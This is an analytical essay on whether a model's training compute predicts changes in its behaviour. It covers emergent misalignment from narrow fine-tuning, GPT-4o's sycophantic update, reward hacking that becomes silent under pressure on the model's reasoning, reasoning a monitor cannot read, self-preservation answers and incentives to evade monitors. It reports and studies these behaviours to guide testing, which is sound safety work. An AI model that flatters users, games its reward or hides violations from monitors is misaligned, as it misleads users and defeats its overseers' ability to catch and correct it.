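The Inverse Scaling Prize (McKenzie and colleagues, 2023) was a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Eleven tasks won prizes. In one, the model must end a famous saying with an unexpected word. Larger models more often gave the familiar ending, presumably because they had memorized it better. Most comparisons were between models of different sizes in the same family, though some families had also been trained to follow instructions.

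In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues ran the same eleven tasks on PaLM models, the largest of which used five times as much training compute as any model in the prize. Performance got steadily worse with scale on only four tasks. It got worse and then better on six, and improved throughout on one. The PaLM models were trained with the same recipe, so more compute alone was enough to reverse the trend. A fivefold increase is close to the increments in the old testing rules, and a developer extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction on most of these tasks.

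*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The study gave models a short user biography that hinted at the user's opinions, then asked each model for its own view. Larger models agreed with the user more often, and the largest, with 52 billion parameters, did so more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and AI research. The study varied model size and the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback separately. Larger models were more sycophantic even without this training, and the training did not remove the sycophancy. These results support monotonic change over the sizes tested, but sycophancy rose from near chance to over 90%, so the change was not tightly bounded.

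The clearest case of a sudden shift comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents in small simulations on slightly wrong rewards. They varied the agents' capability, for example by changing the size of their networks. In one simulation, the agent controls a car joining a highway and is rewarded for the average speed of all traffic. Smaller networks let the car merge. Larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp, because merging slows down the many cars already on the highway. This raised the reward but worsened the average journey time, which was what the reward was meant to improve. Pan and colleagues call such shifts phase transitions. The reward and the environment stayed the same, so capability alone caused the change. These were tiny networks rather than language models, which limits how far the result applies, but the mechanism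 is general. A model can't exploit a flaw in its reward until it is capable enough to find the flaw, and after that, training rewards it for doing so.

### Longer reasoning with the same weights

More recent work has varied how long a model reasons while leaving its training compute and data unchanged. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer. One task is to count the fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The answer is always two, but the question has irrelevant statements about probability in the middle.

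Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little reasoning but only 85% to 90% with long reasoning. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning grew longer. OpenAI's o3 lost less accuracy, perhaps partly because it reasoned more briefly. When the distraction was a snippet of code, o3 improved with a larger reasoning budget, while Opus 4 fell to about 80%. DeepSeek-R1's drop appeared only when the researchers let the model choose how long to reason and ranked five answers to each question by reasoning length. That method is weaker than setting the budget, since a model may reason longer because it is already confused.

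Gema and colleagues also gave the models questions about safety-related attitudes. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer, while other models showed different patterns. These questionnaire answers are weak evidence of whether the model would act to preserve itself.

They also reran tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, and longer reasoning hardly hurt performance. So performance that gets worse with model size doesn't necessarily get worse with thinking time. The exchange rates given earlier between training compute and thinking time are for capability, so a developer can't use them to convert between the two when forecasting a propensity.

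*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) asks whether models fail consistently or erratically. It splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. If a model's squared bias is 3 and its variance is 1, its incoherence is 25%. If a new version's squared bias and variance are both 1, its total error is half as large, but its incoherence is 50%.

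Longer reasoning and longer sequences of actions made failures more incoherent in every model and task the researchers measured. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The total rate of failure can therefore fall while the kind of failure changes, which a single r(B) would not show. The reasoning-length comparisons keep the weights fixed, but comparisons between released models of different sizes are less controlled because developers sometimes train the smaller models partly on the larger ones' outputs.

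### Reasoning that a monitor can't read

One recent result fits a compute limit fairly well. Many developers watch for misbehavior by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. This works less well if the model can do the hard part without writing it down. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues found that models get better at this unwritten reasoning as the perplexity of the base model falls. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation.

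Base-model perplexity is close to what a loss-based K measures, so a small K in pretraining would be some reason to expect little change in unwritten reasoning. There are two problems with relying on this. Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes also improve unwritten reasoning, and draganover argues that such changes can add to the effect of lower perplexity. Unwritten reasoning is also a capability, so a model that can plan a sabotage without writing the plan down may still have no tendency to do so.

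Wang and colleagues also studied controllability, a model's ability to shape its written reasoning when asked to. They found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it. But an earlier OpenAI study found that controllability fell quickly as post-training and thinking time increased, and rose somewhat with model size in two families of open-weight models, though the rise tapered off. The two studies may have looked at different kinds of reinforcement learning or different models. A developer who knows only that B had more reinforcement learning than A can't tell whether controllability rose or fell. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for how well a monitor will work.

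In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported a worry among researchers that monitoring could be fragile to changes in training procedure, data sources and scale. An effective-compute limit constrains only changes in scale.

### Why released models can't isolate compute

Most evidence about the newest models compares one release with the next. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) uses AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models to track several properties that make AI agents easier to oversee. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Compute, data, architecture and post-training all changed between releases, so the comparison can't show how much of the decline came from compute.

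The same applies to deception. The MASK benchmark (Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models under pressure contradict what they say without it. Across 30 models, the larger ones were more accurate but not more honest, which is a reason not to treat truthfulness scores as a measure of honesty. But the models came from different companies and had different post-training, so the result doesn't show how more compute would affect honesty within a single training recipe.

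The difficulty is easy to see in terms of c and t, the earlier labels for the change due to capability and the change due to all other differences in training. Here they need signs, because the two can work in opposite directions. Comparing two releases gives only the sum:

r(B) − r(A) = c + t

If B flatters users exactly as often as A, c and t might both be zero, or greater capability might have added 5 percentage points and better post-training removed 5. In the second case, the developer would be wrong to conclude that compute has no effect. If the next version had the extra capability without a matching improvement in post-training, it would flatter users more often.

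If compute and post-training always increase together, comparing even a long series of releases won't separate their effects on behavior. That requires varying one while holding the other fixed.

### How to test the premise

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to test weaker models before a large training run, try to forecast the run's results, and look for areas where scaling brings unwanted changes. To test whether behavior changes steadily with compute, the weaker models should be a series trained the same way at several scales.

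Suppose a developer trains four smaller versions of A with A's recipe, each with four times the compute of the one before. Their combined cost is about a third of A's training compute, three-quarters of which goes to the largest of the four. The developer runs all five models through the same coding tasks and records how often they cheat:

| Compute relative to A | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| 1/256 | 0.8% |
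| 1/64 | 1.1% |
| 1/16 | 1.3% |
| 1/4 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 2.0% |

As a first check, a straight line fitted to the log-odds of the four smaller models predicts 2.2% for A, compared with a measured 2.0%. The prediction is reasonable, but it is only one forecast.

The developer then refits the line to all five models and extrapolates. The developer should state the error as a prediction interval, which accounts for both scatter around the line and uncertainty about its slope.

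| Next step | Forecast | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2.3% | 1.9% to 2.8% |
| 4x | 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.2% |

With ε at one percentage point, B's rate must stay between 1% and 3%. The 2x step passes, but the 4x step narrowly fails, even though its central forecast is well within the limit. This developer therefore has evidence for k = 2 for this behavior and this recipe.

Measuring rates this precisely takes many runs. With 1,000 runs, a measured rate of 2% has a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%, which is nearly as wide as the range that ε allows. The developer would need roughly 24,000 runs of A and 60,000 of the smallest model to keep chance variation no larger than the scatter in this example. A continuous measure, such as the probability that a model assigns to the cheating answer, may need far fewer runs and can reveal a trend before cheating becomes common.

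The post-training needs as much care as the pretraining. The developer must decide in advance whether "the same" reinforcement learning means the same number of steps or the same share of total compute, because the two diverge as models grow. Training a few of the models with more and less reinforcement learning, as Perez and colleagues did, would show how much the answer depends on that choice. Repeating the smaller runs with several random seeds would show whether the distribution of the behavior across seeds has two peaks. Repeating runs at A's scale is usually too expensive, so the developer has to assume that large models vary between seeds about as much as small ones do.

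Testing a series of models like this can't rule out a threshold just above the largest one. Nothing in the behavior of Pan and colleagues' smaller agents suggested that a larger one would block the ramp. If cheating requires finding a flaw that none of the five models can find, cheating rates will look smooth until a larger model finds it. The developer can reduce this risk by planting flaws of varying difficulty in the tasks and checking which ones each model discovers. If A finds only the easy flaws, the developer can't use its low cheating rate on the hard ones to predict what B will do when it can find them.

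The developer should write down the interval before testing B, then run at least a short version of the same test on B. A result outside the interval is a reason to run the full tests for that behavior, whatever the value of K.

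## Small training changes that alter behavior

The studies of model size mostly varied compute and kept the training recipe roughly fixed. The opposite experiment is to keep compute almost constant and change the data or the reward. The change due to capability, c, is then close to zero, so any shift in behavior must come from t, the change due to everything else in training.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

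In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as 6,000 requests for Python help, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the vulnerabilities. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although its fine-tuning data contained no examples of such behavior.

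Betley's team also trained two control models, one on the same requests with secure answers, and the other on the same insecure answers given to users who said they wanted insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither control became broadly misaligned on the original tests. A developer who had recorded only the training compute and the answers could not have told the second control from the misaligned model. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, calculated how individual examples from those two models' datasets would change a model's weights. The changes often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions, even though the answers were identical.

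Testers measure emergent misalignment by asking a model harmless open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and having another model grade the answers. The rate of misaligned answers varies a lot with the model and the training data. Wang and colleagues cite a replication in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and 99% of its answers were coherent.

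The compute involved is tiny. Suppose each example is 500 tokens long and the developer goes through the data once, as Dubiński and colleagues did in most of their experiments. That is 3 million tokens. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o's pretraining data, but DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens can stand in for it. The number of parameters cancels out of the 6ND formula, so the share is

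3 million ÷ 14.8 trillion ≈ 0.0000002

or 0.00002% of pretraining. By total training compute, K is 1.0000002. If the examples were ten times as long and the developer went through them three times, the share would still be below 0.001%. The 5% of extra reinforcement learning in the earlier worked example is about 250,000 times larger than this fine-tuning run.

Training data other than code can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on datasets of wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset made the model more misaligned than the insecure code did, while matching datasets of correct advice did not make it misaligned. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and subtle errors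 are also the most likely to survive data cleaning.

Reinforcement learning can cause the same problem. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and the model became more misaligned as training went on.

### Why so little training is enough

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features. One feature was most active on text from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. They propose that a model learns many characters from human writing during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, so the model also takes on the rest of those characters' behavior.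 *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination.

Giordani argues instead that the fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training. When Giordani compared three versions of one model, the insecure-code version assigned a harmful answer about the same probability as the original pretrained version did, while the safety-trained version assigned it a much lower one. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues got similar results from a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests and so had little safety training to wear away.

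According to both explanations, the model can already produce the harmful behavior after pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to make it more likely. This matters for a compute limit because switching the model to a villain's style takes very few tokens, even though learning that style may take trillions.

Reversing the change can take just as little training. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are skeptical of such quick repairs. They fine-tuned a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and at first some 40 safe examples seemed to realign it for good. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and further risky advice could misalign the model again. They reproduced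 emergent misalignment itself but consider it less robust than earlier papers claimed. This sensitivity is a further problem for anyone hoping to reuse A's results, because few developers would think to record a change in answer length.

### Misalignment that standard tests miss

A real training set would contain only a few bad examples among many good ones. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in good data can hide misalignment instead of removing it. They tested this by asking the usual questions, then asking them again with cues from the training data, such as requiring the answer as a Python string.

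| Model and fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with cues from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% normal recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about fishing or the sea |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |
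| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary chat examples | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The result in the fourth row changes the original finding, because the teaching data was supposed to be a harmless control. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with and without the cues.

A new model can pass its predecessor's tests even if its behavior has changed, because those tests may not include questions resembling the new training data. A developer who has added a dataset should therefore also write test questions that resemble it, which requires knowing what it contains.

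### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model sycophantic, which OpenAI had not intended. The company finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

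OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company gave no compute figures, but the update consisted mainly of new post-training for an existing model, so K was probably close to 1.

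The tests before release mostly looked good:

- Automated tests of capability and behavior raised no alarm, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.

OpenAI released the model based on the first two and later called that the wrong decision. User ratings were a particularly poor check because training had rewarded the model for pleasing users, and the trial then measured whether users were pleased. A more sycophantic model would likely do well on both.

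The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain some of the flattery. OpenAI didn't list the prompt among the causes, though it edited the prompt as an emergency measure before the full rollback.

Afterward, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", which comes close to rejecting the argument from a low K.

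### Learning to cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned elsewhere. They used the kind of reinforcement learning that the company uses for its real products. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and Anthropic removed the reasoning before grading. Inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, substantially reduced the wider misalignment. The model still learned to cheat, but cheating no longer implied that it was disobeying anyone. Ordinary training on human preferences worked less well, leaving the model misaligned in some contexts.

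Inoculation works for much the same reason as the teaching control and has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for false answers. When they tested it on unrelated questions with the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had been trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's. Training on written reasoning also reduced the misalignment but didn't eliminate it. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the percentages may not carry over to Anthropic's reinforcement learning.

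Other attempts to reproduce the generalization have had mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a version with open models and tools, in which the models learned to hack consistently but became severely misaligned on only some of the tests. When a common penalty for drifting too far from the starting model was added, the models still hacked, but their written reasoning looked like a real attempt to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but the model scored 0% on their main misalignment test. Reward hacking is therefore a good reason to run new tests for deception and sabotage, but a developer can't assume that any one test will catch the effect.

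### Training pressure on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning and changed how visible its cheating was (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

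If hacking itself rose by the same 26%, the number of silent hacks grew by a factor of

1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1

A developer who measured cheating by searching the reasoning for hacking terms would have concluded that the model was cheating less. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. The pressure therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, though this is only one comparison between small runs.

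Anthropic, like Google, has exposed reasoning to training pressure. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, lists grading pressure on written reasoning among the problems, along with a production run that trained directly on misaligned behavior.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes why penalties for bad actions can backfire even when the grading ignores the reasoning. Suppose breaking a rule earns a model an extra reward g, and a monitor catches the violation with probability q and imposes a penalty P. Breaking the rule pays, on average, if

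g > q × P

If a violation brings a gain of g = 1 and getting caught brings a penalty of P = 5, violations increase the model's expected reward whenever the monitor catches fewer than 20% of them. Suppose the new model, B, is slightly better than its predecessor, A, at avoiding detection, so that the share caught, q, falls from 25% to 15%. The reward then switches from favoring obedience to favoring violations, although the developer hasn't changed the monitor or the penalty. Baum's argument concerns incentives and doesn't show that a particular model will respond to them, but it implies that a developer should recalculate this balance whenever the monitor, the penalty or the model's skill changes.

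### What the cases don't show

These cases are arguably weak evidence against the original use of effective compute, which was to estimate capability. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples leaves K close to 1, which implies that capability should barely change, and that seems to be right. Dubiński and colleagues' fish-recipe model did as well as the original model on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. None of the cases involved a model suddenly gaining a dangerous ability at a K of 1, so a small K can still be useful evidence about what a model can do.

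Some of the data was also deliberately bad, and few developers would train a product on thousands of insecure programs or poisonous recipes. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. But OpenAI made GPT-4o sycophantic by accident, so a large change doesn't require deliberately bad data.

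The cases also don't show how often updates go wrong, because people write about the ones that do. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Even if exactly one of the five was bad, and they were a fair sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of bad updates would run from 0.5% to 72%. The cases do show that t can be large when K is almost exactly 1, so a low K is not sufficient evidence that behavior has stayed the same.

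### Changes that should prompt new propensity tests

A developer should therefore keep a second list of triggers that do not depend on compute. Each row of the table comes from at least one of the cases above.

| Change since A's tests | What to test in B |
|---|---|
| A new reward signal, or new weights on existing ones | Whatever the new signal might reward by mistake, such as flattery if it uses user ratings |
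| A new fine-tuning dataset, or a new source or model writing the answers | The standard questions, plus versions with cues from the new data |
| New instructions or prompts during training, including inoculation prompts | Behavior with the training prompt, similar prompts and opposite ones |
| Evidence that the model exploited a flaw in its training tasks | Deception and sabotage, both in coding and elsewhere |
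| A new monitor or penalty, or any grading that can see the reasoning | Actions checked independently of what the reasoning says |
| Several changes combined after separate tests | The finished model, with all the changes together |

A developer can start these tests with eight questions and 100 answers to each, as Dubiński and colleagues usually did. Asking every question with and without the cues brings the total to 1,600 answers. If none of 800 answers is misaligned, the true rate on those questions is probably below 0.4%, assuming the answers are independent. Detecting rare sabotage takes far more runs, and testing for flattery takes conversations longer than a single question.

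The first row is the hardest to apply because nearly every release changes some reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. If it works on production runs, a developer could use it to separate harmless reward changes from those that need a full investigation. Until then, it is safer to run at least the short tests after every reward change, and to rely on K alone only for changes such as a longer pretraining run with the same data mixture and post-training. Even for those changes, the sudden shifts in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation are a reason to check the model's behavior.

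## Other tests of whether an earlier model is similar enough

The published policies now depend almost entirely on judgments about capability, so a developer that wants triggers for changes in reward or training data will have to write its own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have replaced their multiples of effective compute with comparisons between a new model and either a danger threshold or a model they have already assessed. The EU has a more formal comparison, which sets out what a developer must know about the older model before relying on it.

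### Where compute triggers survive

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to run light tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they choose and justify. These points can be based on, for example, training compute, time, stage of development, user access or the amount of computation available when the model answers.

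METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies following the Code, suggests light tests after every twofold increase in effective compute and after each post-training phase. It also suggests them before giving the model new tools, opening it to new teams, or using it for significant internal operations. METR warns that the template doesn't necessarily reflect its view of an ideal policy. The template leaves a blank where the developer should justify its trigger points, so a developer who copies the twofold figure still has to find evidence for it.

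Effective compute also remains in Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, as a measure of how fast AI is progressing. One of the policy's danger thresholds is a doubling of the rate of progress, if AI doing the research is plausibly the cause. If effective compute normally increases 9x in a year, a doubled rate would increase it 81x (9 × 9). The measure helps Anthropic recognize an acceleration, but it doesn't determine when to test a particular model.

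### OpenAI's testing scope

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability threshold, unless the company has already documented safeguards for the risks involved. It gives four examples:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally
- any agentic system, including significant ones used only inside the company, that substantially extends what AI can do
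- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, that makes the old reports no longer reasonably applicable
- an incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability

OpenAI says it can release better models more often because advances in reasoning "unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm". It gives this as a reason to use automated tests that can keep up with the releases, but this is an equally good reason not to rely on training compute to judge whether an earlier model is similar enough.

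Every covered model goes through automated tests with pass marks that OpenAI sets in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The group also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

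The fourth example is partly circular, because OpenAI can't know that an update has brought an unexpected gain until somebody measures it. The framework also lets OpenAI presume that some models are similar to their predecessors. If a model was below the lower of OpenAI's two danger thresholds, distilled, fine-tuned or quantized (stored at lower numerical precision) versions of it ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe capability has increased significantly. This default is sensible for capability but much weaker for propensities, since fine-tuning on 6,000 examples was enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned.

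OpenAI published this version of the framework on April 15, 2025, ten days before it finished rolling out the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The testing scope would not clearly have covered that update, which was incremental and had no reported jump in dangerous capability. The framework is for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It mentions some propensities, including a tendency to undermine safeguards, but mostly as complications once a model already has a dangerous capability.

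OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under California and EU law. OpenAI says it will keep using and developing the 2025 framework alongside the newer one. Legal compute thresholds determine which models the newer framework covers, and its threshold for severe harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It also has risk tiers for loss of control, based partly on a model's ability to deceive and evade monitoring, but most of these tiers are still exploratory.

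### Google's check after post-training

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, requires a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before the first external release of a new frontier model, with an exception for some small, low-risk releases. A later version of the model needs another full assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable.

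Google checks the first condition after a post-training run, which lets it catch gains from reinforcement learning. It compares the versions' origin, size, input and output types, and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run short versions of its dangerous-capability tests to check the second condition.

The second condition directly tests whether the old safety argument still holds. A large improvement in translation might leave that argument intact, while a small improvement in virology could break it if the previous version was just below a threshold. K can't distinguish these cases because it measures how much a model has changed but not how close it was to being dangerous.

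Google also compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, so small improvements can't add up unnoticed. This comparison continues across versions that share a base model, because Google counts versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from one foundational training run. If o1 and o3 were both built on GPT-4o, Google's definition would count all three as versions of one model, and o1 and o3 would still need checks.

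Google hasn't published a number for how large an improvement must be to count as "material". It sets alert thresholds slightly below its danger levels, and may test more often if progress is fast enough to make that margin inadequate. Dropping the 6x figure from the old safety buffer makes the policy more flexible, but an outsider can no longer calculate when the next full assessment is due.

In Google's framework, a model's propensities matter mainly after it reaches the capability level for "stealth and situational awareness". At that level, the model understands its surroundings and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out it significantly undermining human control. Google then assesses misalignment risk periodically and can consider the model's propensities. Below that level, a version that had become more deceptive but not more capable wouldn't meet the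 first condition for a new full assessment.

### Anthropic's two comparisons

Anthropic's version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, keeps the regular risk reports. Between them, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis in two situations:

- It publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analyzed in public.
- It determines that a model in use inside the company could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all the models it has analyzed. It then has 30 days to publish.

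Because the first rule compares capability, a released model that is no more capable than its predecessor but more inclined to deceive wouldn't require an extra analysis. The second rule compares risk, so an internal model with the same change could require one if Anthropic noticed the change and considered the added risk significant. Any required analysis has to cover both capabilities and propensities.

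Under the February version of Anthropic's policy (3.0), the regular report covered internal models that posed significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. The July version (3.4) instead compares internal models with models covered by an earlier report. Suppose a report covers an internal model, X, that is riskier than anything Anthropic has released, and the company then starts using a similar internal model, Y. Under the February version, the next report would cover Y because it is riskier than the public models. Under the July version it might not, because Y is no riskier than X. This avoids repetition, but outsiders may never see the evidence that X and Y are similar. Even so, the report must always cover models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

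Small steps can also add up under the rule for public models. An analysis in a system card, the document that accompanies a release, counts as a public analysis, so each release can set a higher baseline for the next. The regular report limits this accumulation to about six months of progress, or 3.5x to 6.4x effective compute at the illustrative growth rates used earlier.

Anthropic gives outsiders more than an effective-compute multiple, though not always the full evidence. Its policy requires an outside review if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that a reader would need to judge its conclusions. The trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review. The reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they may publish their disagreements.

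### Evidence inherited from earlier models

In February 2026, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, like its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4. Its policy didn't strictly require one, because Anthropic had concluded that the model was below the relevant threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic found it increasingly hard to be confident about this, and the assessment was more subjective than it wanted. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had therefore promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities.

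This rule compares every later model with Opus 4.5, so a series of small steps can't move the baseline. The comparison determines only whether Anthropic writes a report. Within the reports, evidence from earlier models also helps support the conclusion. The 2025 pilot report uses this evidence because the models have similar capabilities, and the August 2026 risk report uses it because their training was similar.

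METR reviewed Anthropic's claim in October 2026 and agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. If that is why the models are safe, a more capable successor could be dangerous even with exactly the same tendencies, so the developer needs to track capability, and K is some help with that. If the models are safe because similar training produced similar behavior, a new reward signal could invalidate the argument even at a K of 1. A developer that relies on both reasons needs to test the next model when capability increases and also when training changes in ways like this.

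Anthropic's policy recommends that the case that sabotage risk is low rely heavily on limited capability at first. As the risk becomes harder to rule out on that basis, the case would add restrictions on what models can do inside the company, monitoring, and evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage. A developer that reuses a conclusion about model A for a later model should therefore also record which reason supported it.

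### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test

The EU Code lets a developer reduce some of its work on a new model by showing that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The developer makes the comparison separately for each major risk, so a new model might meet this standard for biological weapons risk but not for cyberattack risk.

According to METR's template, the reference model has to meet three conditions:

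1. It was on the market before July 10, 2025, or has completed a full assessment under the Code that found its risks acceptable, with a report submitted to the EU's AI Office.
2. The developer has sufficient knowledge of its architecture, capabilities, propensities, safety measures and conditions of use.
3. Neither monitoring nor incident reports give reason to think that it poses an unacceptable risk.

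The second condition usually rules out a competitor's closed model. A developer's own models meet it, as do other models for which the developer has the weights and training details. The first condition allows an older model to serve as the reference even if it never had the Code's full assessment.

The new model must also meet three conditions. First, the developer must find no materially different way the new model could cause the harm. Second, its scores on relevant, up-to-date, lightweight capability benchmarks must not exceed the reference model's by more than a negligible margin of error, though the developer can disregard a minor gain that doesn't materially increase the risk. Third, the developer must know of no other difference, including in propensities or safety measures, that could foreseeably make the new model materially riskier.

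This allows far less growth than the old compute rules did. If each doubling of compute adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a correct answer, as in the earlier examples, a 4x increase would raise a 40% benchmark score to 64%, so a new flagship would rarely qualify. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a more natural use. A company trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at the same time, shows that Opus is safe, and applies similar safeguards to the other two, which leaves very little work specific to the smaller models.

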